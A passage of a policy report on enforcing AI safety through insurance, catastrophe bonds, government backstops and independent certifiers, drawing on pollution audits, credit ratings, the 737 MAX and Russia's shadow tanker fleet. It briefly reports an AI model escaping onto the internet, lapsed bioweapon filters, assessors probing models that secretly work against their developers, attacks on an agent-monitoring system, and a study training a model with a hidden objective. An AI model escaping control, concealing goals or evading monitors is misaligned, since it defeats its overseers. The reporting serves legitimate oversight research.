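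The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want another four to six times that amount for taking the risk. The coupon would therefore be 10–14% a year (2% plus 8–12%). At that rate, $500 million of cover would cost $50–70 million, compared with $30–50 million for insurance at Trout's estimate. In return, the developer would know that the money was already set aside.

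The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%. If investors expected to lose 5% a year, the same formula would give a coupon of 25–35%.

AI Frontiers suggests that five developers might each pay $10 million a year initially. The combined $50 million would support only $350–500 million of cover in total. The proposal's more optimistic forecast is $3–5 billion of cover within years, but that would still be only $600 million to $1 billion per developer, well short of a $2 billion mandate.

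The bond also needs a *trigger*, the event that releases the money. A trigger based on damages awarded in court would be accurate, but victims could wait years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would release the money quickly but might have little to do with the harm. If the trigger had been any escape by a model onto the internet, the Hugging Face breach could have cost investors hundreds of millions of dollars. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which company was to blame, but careful developers' bonds would pay out for other companies' failures. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

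The coupon could also rise or fall with an independent safety rating, which would reward careful developers. That rating would need evidence linking test results to losses, which insurers still lack. Investors might also hesitate because a disaster that triggered the bond would probably lower the value of any AI shares they owned. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, at extra cost.

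AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds didn't sell, that would suggest AI was riskier than developers had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand the risk or disliked the trigger.

### A government backstop

Governments have helped to cover risks that insurers stopped covering. After IRA bombs in London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism damage to British commercial property, and the government helped create a shared reinsurer, Pool Re. In 2002 the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government reinsures the largest terrorism losses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar programme for AI.

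If insurers had to pay the first $20 billion of losses from an AI catastrophe and the government paid the rest, insurers would know their maximum combined loss, so they could offer larger policies. They would also have a reason to study the risk. After 2001, in countries where the state didn't set the price of terrorism cover, companies began to sell models of terrorism risk. Underwriters told Trout that these models were very uncertain but better than nothing.

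The terrorism programme's flat rates would do more harm if applied to AI. The owner of an office building can do little to stop a terrorist attack, so cheap public cover won't make attacks much more likely, but an AI developer decides how carefully to test and contain its models. Trout would have the government charge riskier developers more, perhaps using prediction markets to estimate the risk, though he says the markets need considerable work first.

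China is using public policy more directly to expand AI insurance. In March 2026 its ministries called for a national system of reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content. These are ordinary business losses, so PICC's policies provide little evidence about whether a state could insure catastrophes.

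### Losses that money cannot cover

Some disasters would be too large for any of these arrangements. American property and liability insurers hold $1.1 trillion, about 7% of the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. A government could borrow to pay victims, but taxpayers would then bear the loss. Liability insurance also doesn't pay when nobody can show who caused the harm, which Trout sees as a problem for damage spread thinly across society.

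No payment could compensate for human extinction, since nobody would be left to receive it. Money also can't make up for deaths in a smaller disaster or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Trout suggests that the government could still charge developers a premium for these risks, as a tax on dangerous activity, and could spend the money on prevention.

For losses that money can cover, a government could test the market before passing an insurance mandate. It could ask insurers for binding quotes on policies of $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, and specify which dangers the policies may not exclude. If several insurers offered $2 billion of cover for a premium below 10% of that limit, Trout's view of supply would be too pessimistic. If none offered even $500 million, a mandate would need a mutual insurer, a compulsory pool or public money from the start.

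Insurers' quotes would show whether developers could buy cover, but not whether the price matched the risk. For common failures, claims would show whether it did within a few years. For catastrophes, insurers would have to compare their forecasts with the number of escapes and other near misses, which they could do only if developers had to report them.

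## Whether certifiers stay strict when the certified firm pays

An insurer with no past claims to study has to rely on tests of the models, and so does a government that licenses certifiers. Under most proposals for independent verification organisations, the developer would choose and pay the organisation that tests its models, much as shipowners pay the classification societies that inspect their ships. A certifier that fails a client may lose it to a more lenient rival. Weil expects this pressure to overwhelm certifiers' fear of losing their licences.

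A certifier has more to gain from leniency when the client provides a larger share of its income. Suppose a certifier has five clients that each pay $20 million a year, and one of them deserves to fail. If the certifier fails that client, the client leaves and the certifier keeps $80 million a year. If it passes the client, it keeps all $100 million unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses all its income. The certifier can expect to earn more by passing the client whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%, which is the client's share of its income. With two equal clients the threshold is 50%, and a certifier with only one client has nothing to lose by passing it. There are few frontier developers, so each would probably provide a large share of a specialist certifier's income.

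Certifiers also care about their reputations, and a developer that switched certifiers just after failing would attract suspicion. The calculation can't show how much these concerns restrain either party.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants no longer chose and paid them.

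The researchers picked 233 of the experiment's 473 plants at random for a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then did *back-checks*, returning to a random sample of the plants to measure the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

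Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so a lack of skill or equipment can't explain the false reports.

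Duflo and colleagues also found that plants under the new system cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions vary between plants), mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator was most likely to punish those plants, so honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them.

The experiment introduced all its reforms at once, so it can't show whether central payment would have worked without the back-checks. Checking pollution is also easier than checking AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about what to test in a model and what counts as a dangerous result.

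### Credit ratings, breast implants and the 737 MAX

Weil's own example is the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. A bank that disliked a proposed rating could go to another agency. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top grade in 2006.

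Fees alone may not explain those ratings, because the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Studies of ordinary company bonds isolate the effect of payment better. Until 1974, S&P charged investors for its ratings, while Moody's was already charging the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, and that the gap closed once S&P also began charging issuers.

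Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less useful for predicting which companies would default. The agencies were competing for companies that paid to be rated and wanted high ratings, whereas supporters of licensed certifiers hope that competition will improve certifiers' methods.

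Payment was less clearly to blame in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and inspected it regularly, but PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, so its staff could hide the industrial silicone and falsify the records. French health officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

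TÜV Rheinland depended for its fee on PIP, the French breast implant maker it certified, but its inspectors would have struggled to find the industrial silicone in PIP's implants even if someone else had paid them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to arrive unannounced or to test the implants themselves, though they had to investigate once they had evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. EU rules now require certifiers to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years.

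Checkers are even closer to the firm in aircraft certification, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. On the 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and it admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change.

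The Boeing employees doing the FAA's work depended on Boeing for their jobs. In a 2016 internal survey that a congressional committee later publicised, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. The FAA had also handed Boeing much of the safety assessment of MCAS without fully understanding what the software could do. Paying the checkers from public funds would have reduced the pressure on them, but the FAA would still have needed engineers who understood the software well enough to question Boeing about it.

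### Why Underwriters Laboratories is different

Defenders of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil traces it to 1894, when fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Trout, Dattani and Kvist use the same history in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* to argue that insurers could create similar bodies for AI. Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products, but its mark is still respected.

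According to Weil, UL stays strict even though manufacturers pay it because the person who buys a toaster usually lives in the house it might burn down. Buyers want safe products, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust, and UL's mark would lose its value if UL became lenient. Weil doubts that customers will exert the same pressure over frontier AI, since many of the people a model could harm will never have bought or used it. By that reasoning, an AI certificate would be more reliable for failures that customers care about, such as an agent leaking files, than for help with biological weapons.

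A fire started by a faulty toaster can spread to the neighbours, but it endangers the toaster's owner first. UL has other advantages. Its inspectors visit factories unannounced, many retailers and building inspectors insist on its mark, and investigators can often trace a fire to a particular appliance. An AI certifier could copy the surprise visits, but the rest would be harder to reproduce.

### What an AI certificate can attest

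The best-known AI certificate is for *ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard describes a *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews that an organisation uses to manage its AI. An auditor checks that the organisation has these procedures and follows them. The certificate doesn't cover how the organisation's models behave, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous they may be. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

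Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this serious lapse itself in August 2026. The certificate may still be accurate, since a company can have a sound procedure for finding faults and still take 11 months to find one. But a customer would have been wrong to read it as a statement about the filters.

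AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the standard in 2025 for AI agents, which businesses use to carry out tasks. It combines a yearly audit of a company's safeguards with technical tests at least every three months, and AIUC links it to insurance. Trout and colleagues, two of whom founded AIUC, describe AIUC's job as supplying the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to set prices.

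AIUC's arrangement resembles the early Underwriters Laboratories (UL), provided that insurers who pay the claims can reject a weak standard. AIUC gains when more companies obtain certificates and buy cover, so its incentive to stay strict depends on how much of the resulting losses it bears. Its standard, AIUC-1, was designed for agents in ordinary business use, not for judging whether a developer can safely train its next frontier model.

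The EU is developing standards for high-risk systems under its AI Act, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows them will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review. Most makers of these systems will be able to assess themselves. Frontier models fall mainly under a separate part of the Act, which doesn't require a safety certificate.

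A certifier of frontier models would also have trouble deciding what to certify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that developers rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An honest certifier might therefore have to say that it can't tell whether a model would try to undermine human control.

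### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors don't issue certificates, but their contracts show how much control developers keep when no law sets the terms.

Anthropic went furthest with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

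OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but the terms provide much less.

| Developer | Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | It needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
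| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
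| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often also approve the individual members of an assessor's team. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Boeing's employees knew things about MCAS that the FAA didn't, and an AI assessor who can't talk freely to staff could miss the same kind of warning.

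OpenAI replied that no standards for these assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The terms give Apollo some protection. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

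Even skilled assessors need time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on site for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Assessments with a narrower scope can go better. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research reported that they had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

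Developers also pay some of their assessors. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of its revenue. The money would matter much more to Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the evaluations.

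METR depends less on developers for money. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It still needs developers' permission for access. It also has a tie to the market for certificates, because Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, has served on its board.

### What METR found

METR had already shown that it would criticise a developer that could silence it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It based this partly on the claim that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

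In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

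Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback didn't change any of their conclusions. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had much to lose from suppressing a review by a well-known evaluator. The review was also relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could judge only the evidence Anthropic chose to include.

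A pass-or-fail certificate would have left out the most important finding, which was why the risk was low. Anthropic might have passed, because the reviewers agreed that the risk was low. But if it was low only because the models were weak, that conclusion would stop holding as they improved. A useful certificate would have to list the models it covered, the reason they passed and any new ability that would void it.

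METR had more access for a second review, published in November, but Anthropic also redacted more of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced this conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research. That is a reasonable concern, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where they can't see its evidence. A government agency with the right to read the full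 version could check it for them.

### Ways to keep certifiers strict

The Gujarat experiment supports having the state assign certifiers and pay them from a pool. Either measure alone would still let developers reward leniency. If developers paid into a pool but chose their own certifiers, lenient certifiers would still win more work. A developer that negotiated the fee with a state-assigned certifier could reward a generous report with a larger contract next time. A pool would be easy to fund, since five developers paying $20 million each would provide $100 million a year.

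Random assignment would be harder with so few evaluators. A specialist in biological weapons can't replace one who studies whether models deceive their developers, so officials might have only two or three qualified teams for each job. Rotating the teams every year or two would at least stop a certifier from counting on a long relationship with one developer. The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers hire their own IVOs, though its rules on conflicts of interest could limit their choice.

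Back-checks, in which a second team repeats some assessments, would raise the chance of catching a lenient certifier. In the example of a certifier with five equal clients, leniency stopped being profitable once that chance reached 20%. The second team could reach 20% by repeating a quarter of all assessments, if it caught four out of five false passes among them. Developers would have to preserve the exact version of each model assessed and the records of the first assessment, because a back-check on a newer version could give a different result even if the first assessment was sound.

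Liability for false certificates would give certifiers something to lose beyond their licence, but PIP's victims waited more than a decade for the Paris ruling. A small evaluator couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and a court would struggle to decide whether it had been careless without settled methods for evaluation. The FRONTIER Act prohibits material misrepresentations in an IVO's reports but protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits by victims. A legislature could instead make certifiers liable up to a fixed amount when they skip a required test or conceal a result. Either is much easier to prove than poor judgement.

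Weil's remedy is to have the insurer hire and pay the certifier. This would work best for failures common enough to produce claims, since an insurer would soon notice if developers approved by a certifier kept having accidents. It would help less with the most extreme risks, which premiums barely reflect. Competition for developers' business could also make an insurer hesitate to hire the strictest certifier.

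The best-supported of these remedies are assignment, pooled fees and back-checks, but the evidence covers them only as a package and only for pollution. None would help much if the developer could still decide which staff, models and records the certifier saw. A law would therefore also have to guarantee access, including unannounced visits.

### Testing the certifiers

A government could test certifiers by hiding a dangerous behaviour, with a developer's help, in some of the models they examine and seeing who reports it. Anthropic researchers tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, failed.

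That exercise tested skill and access, since no team had a client to please. To test the effect of payment, officials would let developers choose and pay the certifier in a randomly chosen half of the assessments, and would assign a certifier from a pool in the other half. The certifiers would have to believe that every assessment was real. If assigned certifiers reported 90% of the planted faults and developer-chosen ones reported 60%, about 30 assessments per group would probably be enough to detect the difference.

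The Gujarat researchers also measured whether the plants polluted less. For AI, officials could record how quickly developers fixed each planted fault after a certifier reported it, and whether the same weakness turned up again in the next model.

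## How compulsory insurance is enforced and evaded in shipping and motoring

Even a strict certifier can't influence a company that operates without a certificate. For decades, almost no port would accept a tanker without the right certificates and insurance. But since 2022, hundreds of tankers have carried Russian oil without the insurance that Western ports expect.

### The documents that keep a tanker in business

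Every ocean-going ship should have a *flag state*, the country that registers it and is responsible for making it follow international safety rules. Owners can choose almost any country, and some registries do little vetting. The owner also hires a *classification society*, a private certifier whose surveyors inspect the hull and machinery during construction and regularly afterwards. Many flag states also delegate their own safety inspections to these societies.

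Shipowners usually get liability insurance from a *protection and indemnity club*, a mutual insurer that they run. Twelve clubs, most of them European, form the International Group, which insures about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share their largest claims, so each has a reason to care whether the others insure unsafe ships. The clubs normally require a ship to keep its classification certificate. Owners had very few alternatives to these clubs, according to Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026).

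Tankers must also carry a certificate of insurance against oil pollution claims. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's owner strictly liable for oil pollution, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The owner must insure that liability if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. The flag state issues the certificate once the insurer confirms the cover. Victims of a spill can claim directly from the insurer. Countries that have joined the convention must make sure that tankers using their ports are insured, wherever the ships are registered.

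Port inspectors check these papers and can hold a ship until its owner fixes serious faults. A ship that loses one document can also lose the others. If a surveyor finds a badly corroded hull and the owner refuses to repair it, the classification society withdraws its certificate, the club ends the insurance, and the flag state cancels the pollution certificate. Oil terminals then turn the ship away, so the surveyor's finding stops it from earning money even though the surveyor has no power to arrest it.

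### Iran loses its insurance

A few clubs insured most of the world's tankers, so sanctions could reach those ships through their insurance. Even the clubs outside Europe relied partly on European reinsurers. In 2012 the EU banned its insurers from covering ships that carried Iranian oil, with full effect from July. Many owners stopped loading Iranian oil without naval enforcement.

Iran's exports of crude oil and condensate (a very light oil) fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012, according to the US Energy Information Administration. CSIS attributes the fall to the loss of insurance. But the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments, so insurance probably explains only part of the fall.

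Some of Iran's customers got around the ban. Japan's government promised to cover up to $7.6 billion of liability for each tanker, India allowed state-owned insurers to sell smaller policies, and Iran delivered some oil in its own ships. The trade continued at a lower level because governments that wanted the oil were willing to replace the clubs' cover.

### The price cap on Russian oil

With Russia, Western governments wanted instead to cut the country's income without driving up world oil prices. In December 2022 they barred Western firms from shipping, insuring or brokering Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel (The Week, *How oil tankers have been weaponised*). Russia could sell at or below this *price cap* and keep its Western insurance, or look for ships and insurance elsewhere.

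An insurer can't see what a buyer paid for the oil, so it relies on declarations from traders, who can lie, according to *Ukrainian refinery strikes see Russia's oil product exports hit record lows*, a report by Wickenden and Levi (2026) for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. Wickenden and Levi want insurers to demand a statement from the trader's bank, verified by the bank.

The cap gave Russia a strong reason to build its own fleet. In August 2026, Russia's main grade of crude sold for an average of $69.90 a barrel, while the EU and British cap was $44.10. Russia would have given up about $26 million on each million-barrel cargo sold at the capped price. In one 12-month period, Greek owners sold 127 tankers for $4 billion, or about $31 million each, so the extra revenue from two cargoes sold outside the cap would have exceeded the average price of a tanker. The gain was unusually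 large in August because fighting around the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up oil prices. In January the gap was only about $10–14 a barrel.

### How large and how old the shadow fleet is

Estimates of the *shadow fleet* depend on which ships researchers count. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) defines a shadow tanker as one with no International Group insurance and no owner, manager or flag from the G7 countries or their allies. Other estimates cover ships serving Iran and Venezuela as well as Russia.

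| Date | What the figure counts | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2022 | Shadow ships worldwide | About 200 | Atlantic Council |
| August 2025 | Shadow oil tankers worldwide | 1,140, or more than 18% of all oil tankers | Atlantic Council, from the shipbroker BRS |
| January 2026 | Shadow tankers worldwide | 900–1,500 | The Week |
| May 2026 | Share of Russia's seaborne crude on shadow tankers | 70% | Hilgenstock and colleagues |
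| August 2026 | Shadow tankers that carried Russian oil that month | 150, of which 49% were at least 20 years old | Wickenden and Levi |

Shadow fleet tankers are old because their buyers mostly wanted cheap ships near the end of their working lives. They averaged over 20 years old in 2025, compared with 13 for the legitimate fleet, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Ukrinform's *About 17% of world's tankers belong to Russia's shadow fleet*.

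Russia's crude exports held up much better than Iran's had. In the fourth year of the war they were still 6% above their pre-invasion level, although revenue was lower, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). The price cap's designers wanted the oil to keep flowing, so high exports alone don't show that the cap failed. Wickenden and Levi's conclusion that it held down prices only briefly, and only for some grades of oil, is better evidence of failure. Meanwhile, most of Russia's crude had moved to ships that the clubs didn't insure.

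### Forged policies and borrowed flags

A tanker insured outside the clubs still needs papers that a port or coastguard will accept. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) reports that Ro Marine, a firm that gave an Oslo address, supplied insurance certificates to 255 ships, 76 of which investigators have since tied to the shadow fleet. The firm's supposed approval letter from Norway's financial regulator had the wrong seal and a fake signature, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Uncovers Russian Scheme for Marine Insurance Fraud* (2025). The Oslo office did not exist, and TradeWinds reports that there was no evidence the firm had any assets to pay a claim. Norwegian investigators charged four people in 2025.

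Other shadow tankers have genuine policies from Russian companies. In May 2026, three Russian insurers covered at least 44 of them, about a quarter of those carrying Russian oil. By August, researchers had identified Russian insurance for 52 of 166 shadow tankers, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026). More than 100 had neither International Group cover nor an identified Russian insurer. Even a genuine Russian policy may be hard to collect on, since sanctions can block payments and a foreign victim might have to sue in Russia.

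Ships also claim flags they have no right to fly. At the end of August 2026, 45 shadow vessels with a history of carrying Russian fuel were sailing under false flags. Some had registration papers issued in Cameroon's name by a fraudulent body that had hijacked the country's registry. Cameroon removed 37 ships in the Russian trade from its register in July and August.

A false flag also undermines the insurance certificate, because the flag state is supposed to confirm the cover before issuing the certificate. According to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026), EU forces boarded the tanker Midag in the Mediterranean on 13 November and found that its flag was false, but let it sail on. The ship had claimed to be registered in landlocked Zimbabwe, and a shipping database listed no liability insurer for it.

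### Who pays after an accident?

The tanker Qendil ran aground on the Turkish coast in January 2026, a few weeks after Ukrainian drones attacked it. Ro Marine had insured the ship but since closed down, according to The Maritime Executive's *Two Men Linked to Russian Military Were Aboard Shadow-Fleet Tanker Qendil* (2026). Unless the owner had found another insurer, anyone with a claim would have had to pursue the owner directly. Even a genuine club would probably have refused to pay for the drone damage, because ordinary liability policies exclude acts of war.

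On Christmas Day 2024, the shadow tanker Eagle S struck four data cables and a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The power cable's operators estimated that repairing it would cost about €60 million. The pollution certificate does not cover broken cables, so compensation for their owners depends on the shipowner having money or wider insurance. A Finnish court dismissed the criminal case against the crew.

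Victims of oil spills have more protection. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into an international fund that compensates victims when a shipowner and its insurer can't. Most European coastal states also belong to a second fund, which raises the total available to about $1 billion per spill. Wickenden and Levi warn that a spill from a poorly insured tanker could cost taxpayers more than €1 billion. But where the funds cover the pollution, oil importers would probably pay much of that.

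### Avoiding sanctions and avoiding safety rules

The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, uses the term "shadow fleet" for ships that evade sanctions, evade safety and environmental rules, or avoid the cost of insurance. Their owners have different reasons for leaving the clubs. An owner that carries Russian oil above the price cap may be willing to pay a full premium, but the law forbids Western insurers to accept it. Russia relied heavily on those insurers until the cap took effect. An owner that wants to save money on repairs would avoid the clubs even without sanctions.

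Western insurance remains common where sanctions restrict it less. In August 2026, tankers owned or insured in the G7 countries and their allies carried 72% of Russia's refined oil products, for which the price caps are looser, but only 34% of its crude. Differences between the two trades may explain some of the gap, and some traders probably lied about their prices. Still, the pattern suggests that many shippers would use Western insurance if they could.

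The two kinds of evasion often happen on the same ship. A 22-year-old tanker bought to avoid the price cap also has no club to insist on repairs. The cap therefore harmed safety, because a club that could once have refused to insure a dangerous tanker carrying Russian oil has no such influence over a ship whose cargo the law forbids it to cover. Using an insurance requirement to pursue a second aim can drive some of the riskiest operators away from insurers who could demand repairs.

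Governments could enforce safety rules separately. Countries around the Baltic Sea can detain unseaworthy tankers without proving that they broke sanctions, because the sea has special environmental protection. CEPA's *Why Do Seized Russian Tankers Sail Away* says they have not used this power, partly because some fear Russia's response. Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* instead proposes encouraging flag states to require adequate insurance. That might work with an established registry that cares about its reputation, but not with one run by a forger.

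### Asking, listing and boarding

European governments began by asking for proof of insurance. Twelve countries announced checks in December 2024, and by January 2026 Britain alone had questioned more than 600 suspected shadow vessels. Ships have broad rights to pass through international straits, so a coastal state usually can't stop one just because its answer is unconvincing. Infomarine's *The Daily View* reported that by July 2025 more than 90% of the tankers challenged were responding in some way, whether or not their documents were genuine.

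The checks did help governments identify ships to sanction. Governments recorded refusals and fake policies and shared the results with one another. A ship on the EU's list loses access to European ports, insurance, finance, fuel and tugs, but losing the ports does little harm to a ship that sails between Russia and China. By July 2026, Western countries and Ukraine had sanctioned 1,054 vessels, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Energy's *Monitoring of sanctions against the russian "shadow fleet"* (2026). Yet sanctioned tankers carried 61% of Russia's seaborne crude in August.

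Boarding a tanker is more forceful, but holding it afterwards is difficult. International law lets a warship board a vessel suspected of having no nationality, including one flying a false flag. The EU's naval mission in the Mediterranean had carried out six such boardings by early November 2026, but it has no port of its own to hold ships in. Most tankers that European countries detain sail again within days or weeks, according to The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia's "shadow fleet" has no port* (2026).

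Longer detentions create other problems. Sweden released a tanker in October after holding it for seven months. Schuler (2026), in *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*, reports that the Smyrtos was still anchored off southern England with over 113,000 tonnes of oil on board more than five months after British forces seized it in the English Channel.

Many shadow tankers have responded by moving to Russia's own flag. Tankers under that flag carried 3% of the shadow fleet's oil in May 2025 and 23% a year later. A warship has no similar right to board a properly registered Russian ship, and Russia has begun sending naval escorts. The change makes sanctions harder to enforce, but it has an advantage for safety because Russia is now openly responsible for more of these ships. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* points out that Russia had benefited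 from keeping its distance from them.

On 23 November the European Commission proposed a ban on all tankers insured in Russia. All 27 member states would have to agree, and the Commission has not explained what counts as Russian insurance or how it would enforce the ban, according to PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026). Few such ships use EU ports anyway. The ban could also make a forged policy from another country more useful to an owner than a genuine Russian one.

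### Uninsured drivers

Many American drivers ignore compulsory insurance laws, even though motoring involves no foreign navies or rival registries. *The states with the highest rates of uninsured drivers* (Temple, 2026) cites Insurance Research Council figures showing that 15.4% of drivers had no liability insurance in 2023. The Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025) reports a total of 33.4% when drivers with too little insurance are included, which implies that underinsured drivers outnumber uninsured ones.

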